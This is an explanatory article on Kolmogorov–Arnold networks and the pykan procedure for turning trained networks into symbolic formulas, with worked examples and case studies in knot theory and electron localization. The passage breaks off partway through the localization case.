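# Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the extraction of symbolic formulas from trained models

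## What a Kolmogorov–Arnold network is

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network in which each connection applies its own learned function of one variable, and each node only sums its inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed the design in *KAN* (April 2024) as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard feed-forward network. They named it after the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, whose 1950s theorem inspired it.

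A person can plot a function of one variable. If the curve on a connection looks like a sine wave, the user can replace it with an actual sine, and once every connection has a named function, the network has become a formula. That is the main attraction for scientists, who write much of what they know as short formulas. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the same paper, gives the ellipse and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics as examples. An MLP can reproduce the values of such formulas, but a reader cannot tell from its weights that a cosine or an exponential was involved.

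### Feed-forward networks and the KAN layer

A feed-forward network is a function built in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In an MLP, every node forms a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, adds a constant (the bias) and, except in the last layer, passes the total through a nonlinear function σ. A common σ is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With two layers the whole network is

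f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. The nonlinearity is essential, because weighted sums of weighted sums are still only weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that reduce the error on known examples. The shape of σ stays the same throughout, a point that *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) makes when it sets the two designs side by side. A ReLU network therefore has to imitate a sine by joining straight pieces, and the sine ends up spread over all the weights that position those pieces.

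A KAN drops the fixed σ and puts a learned function where each weight used to be. Write x_{l,i} for the number at node i of layer l, and φ_{l,j,i} for the function on the connection from that node to node j of the next layer. Then

x_{l+1,j} = Σ_i φ_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i}).

Each φ is an edge function, where an edge is a connection in a graph. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, describe the difference between an MLP and a KAN as one of order. An MLP mixes its inputs and then applies the nonlinearity, while a KAN applies its nonlinearities first and then mixes the results.

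The shape of a KAN is the list of its layer widths. A [2,5,1] network has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 2·5 + 5·1 = 15 edge functions. Stacking more layers makes the network deeper, with the sums from each layer becoming the inputs to the edge functions of the next.

The nodes of a KAN only add, but the network can multiply by using the functions on its edges. Liu and colleagues found that a trained KAN computed the product xy through the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). One hidden node holds x + y and the other holds x² + y². The outgoing edges square the first, flip the sign of the second and halve both. A KAN can divide positive numbers by computing exp(log x − log y).

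### The representation theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked whether every continuous function of three variables can be put together from continuous functions of two. He expected the answer to be no. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved him wrong in 1957, and Kolmogorov's version went further than the question, since it needs only functions of one variable and addition. For every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]ⁿ, with n at least 2,

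f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_{q=1}^{2n+1} Φ_q( Σ_{p=1}^{n} φ_{q,p}(x_p) ).

The inner functions φ_{q,p} are continuous and the same for every f; only the outer functions Φ_q change with f. The equality is exact, whereas the universal approximation theorem, the corresponding result for MLPs, guarantees only that a large enough network can approximate f as closely as desired. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws this contrast.

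The Kolmogorov–Arnold formula can be written as a KAN of shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. For two inputs, the shape is [2, 5, 1], with ten inner functions and five outer ones.

Papers on KANs often state the theorem loosely. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, points out that the original result covers only continuous functions on closed, bounded sets such as the cube. Later theorems extend the formula to arbitrary functions and to continuous functions on any bounded domain.

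A more serious difficulty for training such a network is that the theorem does not guarantee well-behaved functions. Schmidt-Hieber (2020) notes in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* that the outer function can vary wildly even when f is smooth. Researchers have argued since 1989 over whether the theorem has any relevance to learning.

Liu and colleagues responded by leaving the theorem's shape behind. Their networks may have any width and any depth, on the expectation that the functions people meet in science mostly break down into smooth steps if there are enough layers to hold them. Their example is

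f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = exp(½(sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))).

The formula nests squares inside sines inside an exponential, and a [4,2,1,1] KAN can represent one of these three operations in each layer. Liu and colleagues trained that network and a [4,9,1] network, the shape the theorem prescribes for four inputs. The three-layer network learned smooth curves and reached a lower error than the two-layer network, which learned violently oscillating functions on some edges and began to overfit as the researchers made its splines finer.

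Liu and colleagues knew of no version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem that corresponds to deeper KANs, and Noorizadegan and colleagues list several ways a KAN differs from the classical construction. A KAN learns its inner functions for each problem, whereas in the theorem they are the same for every function. Its splines are also smooth, but mathematicians have proved that the theorem's universal inner functions cannot be continuously differentiable. So the theorem inspired the architecture, but it does not guarantee that a particular KAN can represent a particular function.

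### Inside an edge function

A computer cannot search over all curves, so each edge function needs a form with finitely many adjustable numbers. Liu and colleagues chose

φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · Σ_i c_i B_i(x).

The first term is a fixed curve, silu(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)), a softened ReLU. The sum is a B-spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. The silu term is included to make training easier, because it carries the signal at the start, when the spline is close to zero. Training sets the coefficients c_i and the two scale factors w_b and w_s.

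To build a B-spline, divide an interval into G equal parts. The G + 1 dividing points, ends included, form the grid. With G = 5 on the interval from −1 to 1 they lie at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The order k is the degree of the polynomial pieces in the KAN papers' usage (some textbooks count one higher), and the usual choice is k = 3, cubic pieces. Each basis function B_i is a small bump that is zero except across k + 1 neighbouring intervals. The standard recipe for the bumps is a recursion on the degree. At degree 0, B_{i,0}(x) is 1 between grid points t_i and t_{i+1} and 0 elsewhere; after that,

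B_{i,k}(x) = (x − t_i)/(t_{i+k} − t_i) · B_{i,k−1}(x) + (t_{i+k+1} − x)/(t_{i+k+1} − t_{i+1}) · B_{i+1,k−1}(x).

The recursion needs k extra grid points beyond each end of the interval and yields G + k bumps, each with its own coefficient. Because each bump is narrow, adjusting one coefficient changes the curve only near that bump. When k = 1, the bumps are triangles, the coefficients are the heights of the curve at the grid points, and the curve is straight between neighboring grid points.

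Each spline covers a bounded interval, but the values it receives shift as the network trains. Liu and colleagues' software therefore adjusts the grid to match. For example, if values between −3 and 3 start arriving at an edge, its grid stretches to that range. The user can also make the grid finer partway through training. The software then fits a new spline with more coefficients to the old curve, and training continues from there.

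A [2,1,1] KAN can exactly represent the function exp(sin(πx) + y²), which Liu and colleagues often use as a test case. One edge computes sin(πx), another computes y², the hidden node adds the results, and the last edge takes the exponential of the sum. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, the first two edges give 1 and 0.25, the hidden node gives 1.25, and the output is exp(1.25), or about 3.49.

Splines can now replace the exact functions. To keep the arithmetic short, we use k = 1, w_b = 0 and w_s = 1, and set every coefficient to the curve's true height at its grid point. With G = 5, the value y = 0.5 lies three quarters of the way from 0.2 to 0.6, so that edge returns 0.25 · 0.04 + 0.75 · 0.36 = 0.28, while the true square is 0.25. The other edges work the same way, but the last one has a grid from −1 to 2, the range of values the hidden node can take.

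| | Exact functions | Spline, G = 5 | Spline, G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from x | 1.000 | 0.860 | 0.951 |
| Edge from y | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.260 |
| Hidden node | 1.250 | 1.140 | 1.211 |
| Output | 3.490 | 3.263 | 3.393 |

A finer grid brings the output closer to the target function, and the error shrinks faster with higher-order pieces. Liu and colleagues prove that if a function can be represented by sufficiently smooth edge functions, there are splines whose error shrinks at least as fast as G^(−(k+1)). Doubling G then cuts the error bound by a factor of 4 for straight pieces (k = 1) and 16 for cubic ones (k = 3).

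That result applies to the best possible splines, which training on limited data may not find. Liu and colleagues fitted the same function with a [2,5,1] network and 1,000 training samples. The error on new data fell until G was around 50 and then rose, because the network had more coefficients than the samples could determine. A [2,1,1] network, which has fewer edges, reached a lower error.

These coefficients make a KAN larger than an MLP of the same shape. With L layers of N nodes each, a KAN has on the order of N²L(G + k) parameters, compared with N²L for the MLP. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts. They imply that a [2,5,1] KAN with G = 5 and k = 3 has 15 · 8 = 120 spline coefficients, or 150 parameters with the two scale factors on each edge. An MLP of that shape has 21 parameters, including biases. Liu and colleagues say that a KAN usually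 needs far fewer nodes than an MLP for the same task, but that KANs can be slower to train, partly because of the recursion that computes the splines.

KANs can use Chebyshev polynomials, Fourier series, wavelets or other families of curves instead of B-splines. Noorizadegan and colleagues review these variants. Liu and colleagues built their formula extraction on the B-spline version.

### Symbolic regression, fit and recovery

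Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits given data. Ordinary regression starts with a chosen form, such as a straight line, and finds only its numbers. Symbolic regression must also find the form, using building blocks such as addition, multiplication, sines and logarithms. Liu and colleagues, who designed KANs, regard the existing methods as brittle and hard to debug because they either succeed or fail, with little in between for a user to inspect. This is their judgement of competing methods, so it deserves some caution. A KAN's curves change gradually during training, and the user can look at them at any stage. If the data come from a function outside the set of building blocks, such as a Bessel function, the KAN's splines can still approximate it numerically.

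Extracting a formula from a trained KAN involves pruning, which removes nodes or connections that contribute little, and snapping (called symbolification in the KAN papers), which replaces each remaining edge function with a named function with fitted shifts and scales. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026) uses both steps to get closed-form expressions for the energy stored in a stretched elastic material.

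Success can mean three things. A network fits if its predictions are close to held-out data, which was not used in training. A formula can fit in the same sense. The third kind of success is recovery, where the formula is the one that generated the data, up to algebraic rearrangement. For example, exp(y²) · exp(sin(πx)) counts as the same answer as exp(sin(πx) + y²). Recovery is a much stricter test than fit.

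A formula can fit the data well without being the one that generated it. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity equal to cos(y), with y always between −0.5 and 0.5. The formula 1 − y²/2 differs from the cosine by at most 0.003 on that interval, so with measurement errors of 0.01, few realistic datasets would be enough to tell the two apart. At y = 3, however, the cosine is −0.99 and the other formula gives −3.5. Either formula can predict values inside the measured range, but a scientist looking for the underlying law needs to know which is right.

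Some recent authors keep this distinction. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) fits six simple kinds of function to the most active edges of its networks, and calls this "a smoothness and complexity check, not a claim of symbolic identification". This caution is sensible because directly testing whether a formula has been recovered requires already knowing the formula that generated the data. Experimenters usually know it only when they made the data themselves or drew them from established physics. For other data, there may be no short formula to find.

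Three questions about KANs remain in dispute. When snapping produces a formula that fits, how often is it the right one? How well does extraction work on problems with more than a few variables or without a simple answer? And can we learn anything about ordinary transformers, the networks behind today's language models, by studying a network designed to be readable?

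## How a trained network is turned into a formula

The 2024 procedure has five steps: train the network with a penalty on unnecessary connections, prune it, replace the remaining edge functions with named functions that approximate them, retrain the constants, and print the resulting formula. Liu and colleagues released it as part of pykan, a Python package. Their worked example is exp(sin(πx) + y²), which a [2,1,1] KAN can represent exactly. The user in the example does not know this and starts with a [2,5,1] network, which has five hidden nodes instead of one. *Example 4*, a tutorial in the pykan documentation, runs the same extraction on 1,000 training points and prints the intermediate numbers.

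### Training with a sparsity penalty

If training rewards only accuracy, nothing stops the network from spreading its work over all five hidden nodes. The usual remedy in an MLP is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, so that training shrinks any weight that does not pay for itself. To carry this over to KANs, Liu and colleagues define the size of an edge function as its average absolute output over the N training examples:

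|φ|₁ = (1/N) Σ_s |φ(x^(s))|,

where x^(s) is the value that reaches the edge on example s. The size of a whole layer, |Φ|₁, is the sum of the sizes of its edge functions.

Liu and colleagues found that this penalty alone did not make KANs sparse enough, so they added an entropy term for each layer:

S(Φ) = −Σ_{i,j} p_{i,j} log p_{i,j}, with p_{i,j} = |φ_{i,j}|₁ / |Φ|₁.

Here p_{i,j} is one edge's share of the layer's total size. The entropy is zero if a single edge accounts for the entire total and largest if all edges have equal shares.

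The L1 penalty can be the same whether a network computes a function through one hidden node or spreads it over five. In the example, one network could have a single active hidden node that holds h = sin(πx) + y², with an outgoing edge that computes exp(h). Another could hold h/5 at each of five hidden nodes, with outgoing edges that turn an input u into exp(5u)/5. The five outputs add up to exp(h), so the two networks make identical predictions, and their L1 penalties are equal because five edges of one fifth the size add up to one edge of full size. The five-node network's entropy is higher by log 5, or about 1.61, in each layer, so only the entropy term makes the total penalty lower for the network with one active node.

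The full training objective is

ℓ_total = ℓ_pred + λ( μ₁ Σ_l |Φ_l|₁ + μ₂ Σ_l S(Φ_l) ),

where ℓ_pred is the prediction error, λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and μ₁ and μ₂ set the balance between its two parts. Liu and colleagues usually set μ₁ = μ₂ = 1. The tutorial uses λ = 0.01 and weights the entropy ten times as heavily as the L1 size. The penalty competes with accuracy. In the example, the entropy of the first layer could fall to zero only if the network ignored x or y altogether, and the prediction error would then rise sharply.

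After 20 optimisation steps, the tutorial's network has a root-mean-square error of 0.13 on test data, for a target that ranges from about 0.37 to 7.39. This is a rough fit, but the structure is already visible. According to Liu and colleagues, four of the five hidden nodes look useless at this stage.

### Pruning

Pruning removes those four nodes. Each hidden node gets an incoming score, the size of the largest edge function leading into it, and an outgoing score, the size of the largest one leading out. For node i of layer l these are

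I_{l,i} = max_k |φ_{l−1,i,k}|₁ and O_{l,i} = max_j |φ_{l,j,i}|₁.

Pruning keeps a node only if both its scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. A node with a low score either receives almost nothing to pass on or has almost no effect on the next layer. In the example, pruning leaves a [2,1,1] network with three edge functions instead of fifteen.

The scores can mislead because the L1 size of an edge function takes account only of that edge. *KAN 2.0*, the 2024 follow-up paper that introduced the next version of pykan, acknowledges this weakness. Suppose that the two edges into the hidden node carry sin(πx)/100 and y²/100, and that the outgoing edge multiplies its input by 100 before taking the exponential. The predictions are exactly right, but for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the incoming edges have sizes of about 0.006 and 0.003, so the 0.01 rule would delete the only node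 that contributes to the output. The L1 penalty encourages this problem during training, since shrinking the inner functions reduces the penalty.

*KAN 2.0* replaces the L1 size with an attribution score based on how much the values on edges and nodes vary across the data, so a large but constant output no longer counts as important. Later versions of the software can also prune single edges (default threshold 0.03) and whole input variables (default threshold 0.01). These defaults come from *src.environment.problem.SOO.COCO_BBOB.kan.MultKAN*, the documentation for MetaBox's copy of the pykan code.

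In the tutorial, the pruned network trains for another 20 steps, this time without the penalty, and its test error falls from 0.13 to 0.0048. This extra training matters a great deal for the next step.

### Snapping an edge function

The user must now identify three curves. A user who recognises them as a sine, a parabola and an exponential can enter those names directly. Otherwise, pykan suggests candidates from its function library, which includes powers and their reciprocals, the sine, the exponential, the hyperbolic cosine (cosh) and several S-shaped and bell-shaped curves.

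A learned curve will rarely match the textbook version of a function, because the hidden nodes can work in any units. If the hidden node in the example happens to hold h = 2(sin(πx) + y²) + 1, the last edge has to learn exp((h − 1)/2) to compensate. The software therefore fits

y ≈ c·f(ax + b) + d,

where x is the value that enters the edge, y is the value that leaves it and f is the candidate. The constants a and b stretch and shift the input, while c and d do the same for the output. In the case just described, the fit would be a = 0.5, b = −0.5, c = 1 and d = 0.

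For each candidate f, the fit proceeds as follows:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the pairs (x, y) on the edge.
2. Lay out a grid of trial values for a and b, by default between −10 and 10.
3. For each pair (a, b), compute z = f(ax + b). The remaining problem, y ≈ cz + d, is a straight-line fit, and linear regression gives c as the covariance of z and y divided by the variance of z, and d as the mean of y minus c times the mean of z.
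4. Keep the best pair (a, b), lay a finer grid around it, and repeat.

The two pairs of constants are fitted differently because c and d have an exact solution once a and b are fixed, while a and b sit inside f and generally have no such solution. Using a grid over the whole range of a and b also reduces the risk of settling on the wrong frequency for a sine, which could happen if the search only took steps that lowered the error.

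The software scores each fit by r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the fit's squared error to the squared deviation of y from its mean. A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit no better than a constant scores 0. *kan package*, the reference page for an early version of pykan, describes one command that lists the five candidates with the highest r² for a chosen edge and another that replaces every edge function with its top candidate.

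The tutorial runs the ranking before and after the extra training. The results for the three edges were:

| Edge | True function | Top candidate before extra training | r² of true function before | Top candidate after | r² of true function after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x to hidden node | sine | sine | 0.9981 | sine | 0.99999 |
| y to hidden node | square | cosh | 0.9885 | square | 0.9999997 |
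| Hidden node to output | exponential | sine | 0.9914 | exponential | 0.999999 |

Before the extra training, the exponential ranked only tenth among the candidate functions for the last edge, although an r² of 0.99 would count as excellent in most statistical work. With four free constants, many smooth functions can match one another over a short interval, so the ranking depends on small differences in fit. The tutorial recommends training the network to high accuracy before snapping it.

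### Retraining and printing

Snapping replaces the 30 parameters on the pruned network's edges with twelve constants, four per edge. The grid search chose these constants one edge at a time, by matching splines that contained errors. The last round of training adjusts all twelve together to fit the original data.

In the tutorial, the test error then drops to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Liu and colleagues treat a drop to machine precision, the limit of the computer's arithmetic, as the sign that the user has found the correct expression. With cosh in place of the square, the tutorial's error stays at about 0.001. This check is strong but needs noise-free data, because with measurement errors of 0.01, even the right formula could not bring the error down to 10⁻¹¹.

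To print the formula, pykan passes the edge expressions to SymPy, a computer algebra package, which substitutes them into one another. The printed result is

1.0·exp(1.0·y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

This is the formula that generated the data, if 3.14 is read as π. The early version of the software rounds constants to two decimals by default and does not identify them. Using 3.14 literally would introduce errors of up to about 0.005 on the training range, much larger than the network's own error.

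### Products and quotients

Most scientific formulas multiply or divide variables, and a 2024 KAN has to do both with its edge functions. For products it can use the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²).

Multiplying x and y takes a [2,2,1] network. For x = 3 and y = 2, the hidden nodes hold x + y = 5 and x² + y² = 13, and the output is 25/2 − 13/2 = 6.

Division of positive numbers, through exp(log x − log y), needs only a [2,1,1] network. For 6/3, the hidden node holds 1.792 − 1.099 = 0.693, and the exponential of that is 2. *KAN 2.0* gives a version of the logarithmic trick for products that allows negative numbers too:

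xy = exp(log(x + c) + log(y + c)) − c(x + y) − c²,

where c is large enough to make x + c and y + c positive.

These constructions show that a KAN can represent a product, but the product is hard to read from the extracted formula. The [2,2,1] network would give ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²), which the user would have to expand to find xy. The squared terms also cancel only if the constants are exact. If the fit gave 0.49x² instead of 0.5x², the expanded formula would be xy + 0.01x², and the second term would have no meaning in the original problem.

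The user also cannot know in advance which identity to look for. Liu and colleagues' network used the one above, while the network in *KAN 2.0* used xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. In *Interpretability 1*, a later pykan tutorial, a [2,5,1] network trained on xy follows this second identity only approximately.

*KAN 2.0* deals with the problem by adding optional multiplication nodes, which multiply two or more incoming sums. These nodes have no trainable parameters, so the sparsity penalty works as before. *Interpretability 1* trains a network with five addition nodes and two multiplication nodes on the same product. After pruning, the remaining useful edges are straight lines, and the software prints x₁x₂, with a test error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Users of later versions can therefore recover a product directly if they include a multiplication node in the starting network.

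### Changes to the scoring of candidates

Later versions of pykan rank candidates by complexity as well as r². In *Interpretability 1*, the output lists a complexity value c beside each r² (this c is unrelated to the constant in the affine fit). A straight line has complexity 1. The software can also snap an edge function to zero, as it does for two edges in that tutorial, so snapping can now partly replace pruning.

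According to the MetaBox documentation, one function converts r² into bits, the unit of description length in information theory, and another converts complexity into bits. The weight_simple parameter, 0.8 by default, then sets how much simplicity counts against accuracy in the ranking, and higher values favour simpler functions.

This is reasonable when the candidates' r² values differ only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. If a parabola and a hyperbolic cosine fit almost equally well, most scientists would try the parabola first. But the weight encodes a preference about formulas and adds no information about the data. A user who studies hanging cables, whose shape really is a hyperbolic cosine, might want a different setting. More recent designs change the network itself. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025), for example, presents a variant that uses symbolic terms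 where they suffice and dense splines elsewhere.

### Where a person decides

The software can run every step without supervision, but the result depends on choices that a person has made, such as the network's starting shape. A [2,5,1] network contains the [2,1,1] network that the example needs, and pruning can find it. But pruning only removes parts of a network, so it can't help one that starts with too few layers or nodes. A user who already suspects a formula can start from that formula instead, using a tool in *KAN 2.0* that compiles formulas into KANs. The tool parses the formula into a tree of operations, rearranges the tree into layers and puts the named functions on the edges. The user can then widen or deepen the network and train it on data to see whether the formula needs correction. The tool handled all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset, a collection of physics formulas.

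The user also chooses the input variables. *KAN 2.0* illustrates this with the relativistic mass of a moving body, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light. A network that receives m₀, v and c needs two layers. Physicists often work with β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²). If the user adds these as inputs, one layer is enough, because m = m₀γ.

Even then, two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different networks. One had two edges and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁶. The other also used β, had three edges and reached only 10⁻⁴. At low speeds γ is close to 1 + β²/2, so β carries much of the same information as γ. The simpler network was also more accurate, so the choice was easy. A user who trained only once might have got the other network and had no reason to doubt it.

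The function library affects the answer even more directly. The *kan package* page reports that, for a network trained on exp(sin(πx) + y²), snapping with the default library gives a sine, a hyperbolic cosine and an arctangent. A library containing only the exponential, the sine and the square gives the right three functions. Yet the two wrong functions in the default run had higher r² values (0.9978 and 0.9997) than the correct ones in the restricted run (0.9963 and 0.9980). Restricting the library added information that the fitted curves did not contain. This is legitimate if the information comes from knowledge of the subject, but much less so if it comes from knowing the answer to a test problem.

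The last step is to accept or reject each suggestion. The automatic command always takes the top candidate, but a person can choose a lower-ranked one because it makes physical sense, or decide that the network needs more training first. In Liu and colleagues' account of the example, the user first tries to identify the functions by looking at the plot and turns to the suggestions only if that fails.

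### The argument for interactive extraction

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary symbolic regression would be a reasonable tool for their example. They argue for using a KAN instead partly because its curves change gradually during training, which they say makes the results more robust. In a symbolic regression program, by contrast, replacing one symbol can change the predictions abruptly.

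The argument applies to training, but snapping is still a choice between distinct functions. The KAN reduces the number of options to test by letting the user fit each edge separately. With 15 candidates and three edges, there are 15³ = 3,375 possible combinations of functions, but only 45 fits of one candidate to one curve. This saving holds if the network has found the right structure and its curves are accurate enough to judge each edge separately. In the tutorial, the ranking failed before the extra training, when the curves were less accurate.

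The other argument for the method is that the user can intervene between steps. The plots draw edge functions with small outputs faintly, so the important ones stand out. If an edge looks wrong, the user can remove it, assign a named function to it, or undo an earlier assignment and train again. Later versions also save the network after each change, so the user can return to an earlier state. In the example, someone who doubted the hyperbolic cosine could replace it with a square, retrain, and see whether the error fell.

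Liu and colleagues give Bessel functions as an example of a target outside the library. These functions describe, among other things, how a circular drum vibrates, and they cannot be written as a finite combination of the usual named functions. *Example 5*, another pykan tutorial, trains a [2,5,1] network on exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function. The oscillating curve appears on one of the edges, but none of the software's suggestions matches it.

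The user can snap the other edges to symbolic functions and leave this one as a spline, which gives a formula containing one numerical curve. A specialist might recognise the curve from its plot and add the Bessel function to the library. Otherwise, the spline can predict values within the range of the training data but provides no formula for extrapolating beyond it.

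## The case for KANs as instruments of discovery

Liu and colleagues present KANs as collaborators for scientists, and they doubt that a fully automated AI scientist is the right aim. Researchers in different fields disagree about which functions count as simple, and these preferences are hard to write into a training objective. A program that searches without human input may therefore return a formula its user can't use. With a KAN, the user can apply these preferences while turning its learned curves into a formula.

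According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Ziming Liu and his adviser, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, had been trying with little success to make neural networks more understandable for scientific use when Liu turned to the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. Tegmark at first expected this approach to fail too.

Many of the tests in the first KAN paper used formulas the researchers picked themselves. Most of the evidence for KANs as tools of discovery comes from two larger studies, in knot theory and condensed matter physics.

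### Predicting the signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots count as the same if one can be deformed into the other without cutting. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under any such deformation. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra. The signature, an even integer, is an algebraic invariant.

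Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already worked on the signature together with mathematicians. They trained an MLP to predict it from geometric invariants and then measured which inputs affected the predictions most. Three stood out: the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ_r and μ_i. The mathematicians noticed that the signature closely follows a combination of the three, which they called the slope:

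slope = λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²).

They then proved a new theorem that bounds the difference between the slope and twice the signature. An ordinary MLP had therefore already helped people make a discovery on this problem. The question was whether KANs could make the same work easier.

Liu and colleagues trained a [17,1,14] KAN, with 17 invariants as inputs and one output for each of 14 possible signatures. It reached 81.6% accuracy on test data with about 200 parameters, while DeepMind's MLP had reached 78.0% with about 300,000 parameters. The KAN has a single hidden node, so it adds up 17 curves, one per invariant, and converts the total into 14 scores. A person can look at all 17 curves at once. The largest was the curve for μ_r, with smaller contributions from μ_i and λ. A second KAN given only these three inputs still reached 78.2%.

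DeepMind's analysis had ranked μ_i above μ_r. To check the difference, Liu and colleagues trained on each variable separately and got 65.0% accuracy with μ_r and 43.8% with μ_i. The collaborator argument is strongest in cases like this, because the plot suggested something specific and a quick experiment supported it.

The size comparison is much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues report that, soon after their preprint appeared, the Shi Lab at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy. That result is public but unpublished. DeepMind's network was evidently far larger than the problem required. The KAN's remaining advantage is that its plot showed the important variables without a separate sensitivity analysis.

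### Six formulas for one invariant

Liu and colleagues next looked for the slope formula itself. They trained KANs of several shapes on the three important variables and automatically replaced the learned functions with symbolic ones. They then tried two more approaches that assumed more about the formula's form.

| How the formula arose | Formula | Test accuracy | r² with signature |
|---|---|---|---|
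| Mathematicians, after DeepMind's analysis | λμ_r/(μ_r² + μ_i²) | 83.1% | 0.946 |
| [3,1] KAN, automatic | A sum of one-variable terms | 62.6% | 0.837 |
| [3,1,1] KAN, automatic | The tangent of a sum of exponentials | 71.9% | 0.871 |
| [3,2,1] KAN, automatic | Nested exponentials with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent | 84.0% | 0.947 |
| [3,2,1] KAN, then a fitted ratio of polynomials | 4.76λμ_r/(3.09μ_i + 6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i²) | 82.8% | 0.946 |
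| One [3,1] KAN divided by another | (2.94 − 2.92(1 − 0.10μ_r)²) / (0.32(0.18 − μ_r)² + 5.36(1 − 0.04λ)² + 0.50) | 77.8% | 0.925 |

The automatic procedure produced the most accurate formula, which beat the mathematicians' formula by almost one percentage point but contains about twenty fitted constants. Its values match the slope with an r² of 0.997, so it is close to a numerical copy of the slope in an unrecognisable form. The extra accuracy gives little reason to prefer it, since the slope itself only approximates the signature to within a bound. A mathematician could start a proof from the short expression but would struggle to do so from the long one.

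The near match at 82.8% has the right numerator, and its denominator contains both squares. But the squares should have equal weights, and the fitted weights are 6.05 and 3.54. The term 3.09μ_i has no counterpart in the slope. More importantly, this formula appeared only after Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, as the slope is. They acknowledge that KANs need such additional assumptions to get from the long expressions to the mathematicians' formula. A team without the answer might have tried the same assumption, since ratios of polynomials are common, but it would have had no particular reason to stop at the resulting formula.

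The last formula rests on a weaker assumption, that the answer is a quotient of two simple sums. The two networks did not use μ_i, although it was an input. For small μ_r, the numerator is roughly 0.02 + 0.58μ_r, so the formula keeps the proportionality to μ_r but not the true denominator. It still predicts the signature correctly 77.8% of the time.

### Searching without a target

DeepMind's team chose the signature as the quantity to predict. Without such a hunch, someone exploring 18 invariants would have 2¹⁸ − 2 = 262,142 ways to divide them into inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues propose to avoid this choice by looking for any function f of all 18 variables that is zero on real knots but not everywhere.

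They turn this into a classification task. The real examples are rows of invariants from actual knots. For the fake ones, they shuffle each invariant separately across the whole dataset, which preserves the values of each invariant but destroys the relations between them. An [18,1,1] KAN must output 1 for real rows and 0 for fake ones. They fix its last edge function to a narrow bell curve, exp(−x²/2w²), which is close to 1 only when x is close to zero. To score well, the network has to make the sum at its hidden node nearly zero for real knots, and that gives a relation of the form

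g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₈(x₁₈) = 0.

Training with 100 random seeds and two strengths of the sparsity penalty produced 200 networks, which fell into three groups. One group again showed that the signature depends on μ_r and λ. In another, the active curves were all logarithms, and together they implied that the cusp volume V equals μ_rλ. This is true by definition, though nothing in the set-up indicated it. The third group linked a geodesic length to the injectivity radius, and a scatter plot then showed that the relationship was a well-known inequality.

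Liu and colleagues conclude that the three relations are probably reliable but that they had "not discovered anything new yet". Their co-author Wang still puts "new" in quotation marks when describing the relations in *Singularity Formation* (2026), a Caltech doctoral thesis.

The method passes a useful test here, because it found true relations that nobody had specified in advance. However, a network with one hidden node can only find relations that can be written as sums of one-variable functions, possibly after taking logarithms, as with V = μ_rλ. The random seed also determines which relation the network finds. In a trial with six variables and two planted relations, one seed revealed the first and another the second, and Liu and colleagues had no systematic way to obtain a complete list.

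### Localized and extended electrons

In a regular crystal, an electron's wave function can spread over the whole material, which then conducts electricity. Disorder can confine the wave function to a small region, an effect called Anderson localization. Some models have both kinds of state, separated by a boundary called the mobility edge. Physicists want formulas for these boundaries.

To tell the two kinds of state apart, Liu and colleagues use a number D computed from the wave function ψ on N sites:

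D = −log(Σ|ψ_n|⁴) / log N, where Σ|ψ_n|² = 1.

If the electron sits on a single site, the sum of fourth powers is 1 and D = 0. If it spreads evenly, each |ψ_n|² is 1/N, the sum is 1/N, and D = 1.

The paper uses simulated data from three one-dimensional models, whose mobility edges theorists had already derived, to train KANs to classify states as localized or extended. The last edge function is a fixed S-shaped curve, so the boundary between the two classes lies where its input, g, equals zero. The paper presents the work through Alice, a hypothetical doctoral student who inspects the network and makes the decisions.

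In the easiest case, the mosaic model, Alice wants to find the boundary value of the potential strength λ at each energy E. She assumes g = λ − h(E), fixes the function of λ to be a straight line, and lets the network learn h. The learned curve agrees well with the theoretical one.

The generalized Aubry–André model has a further parameter α, which changes the shape of the potential, and a phase φ. The theoretical boundary is

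αE + 2λ − 2 = 0.

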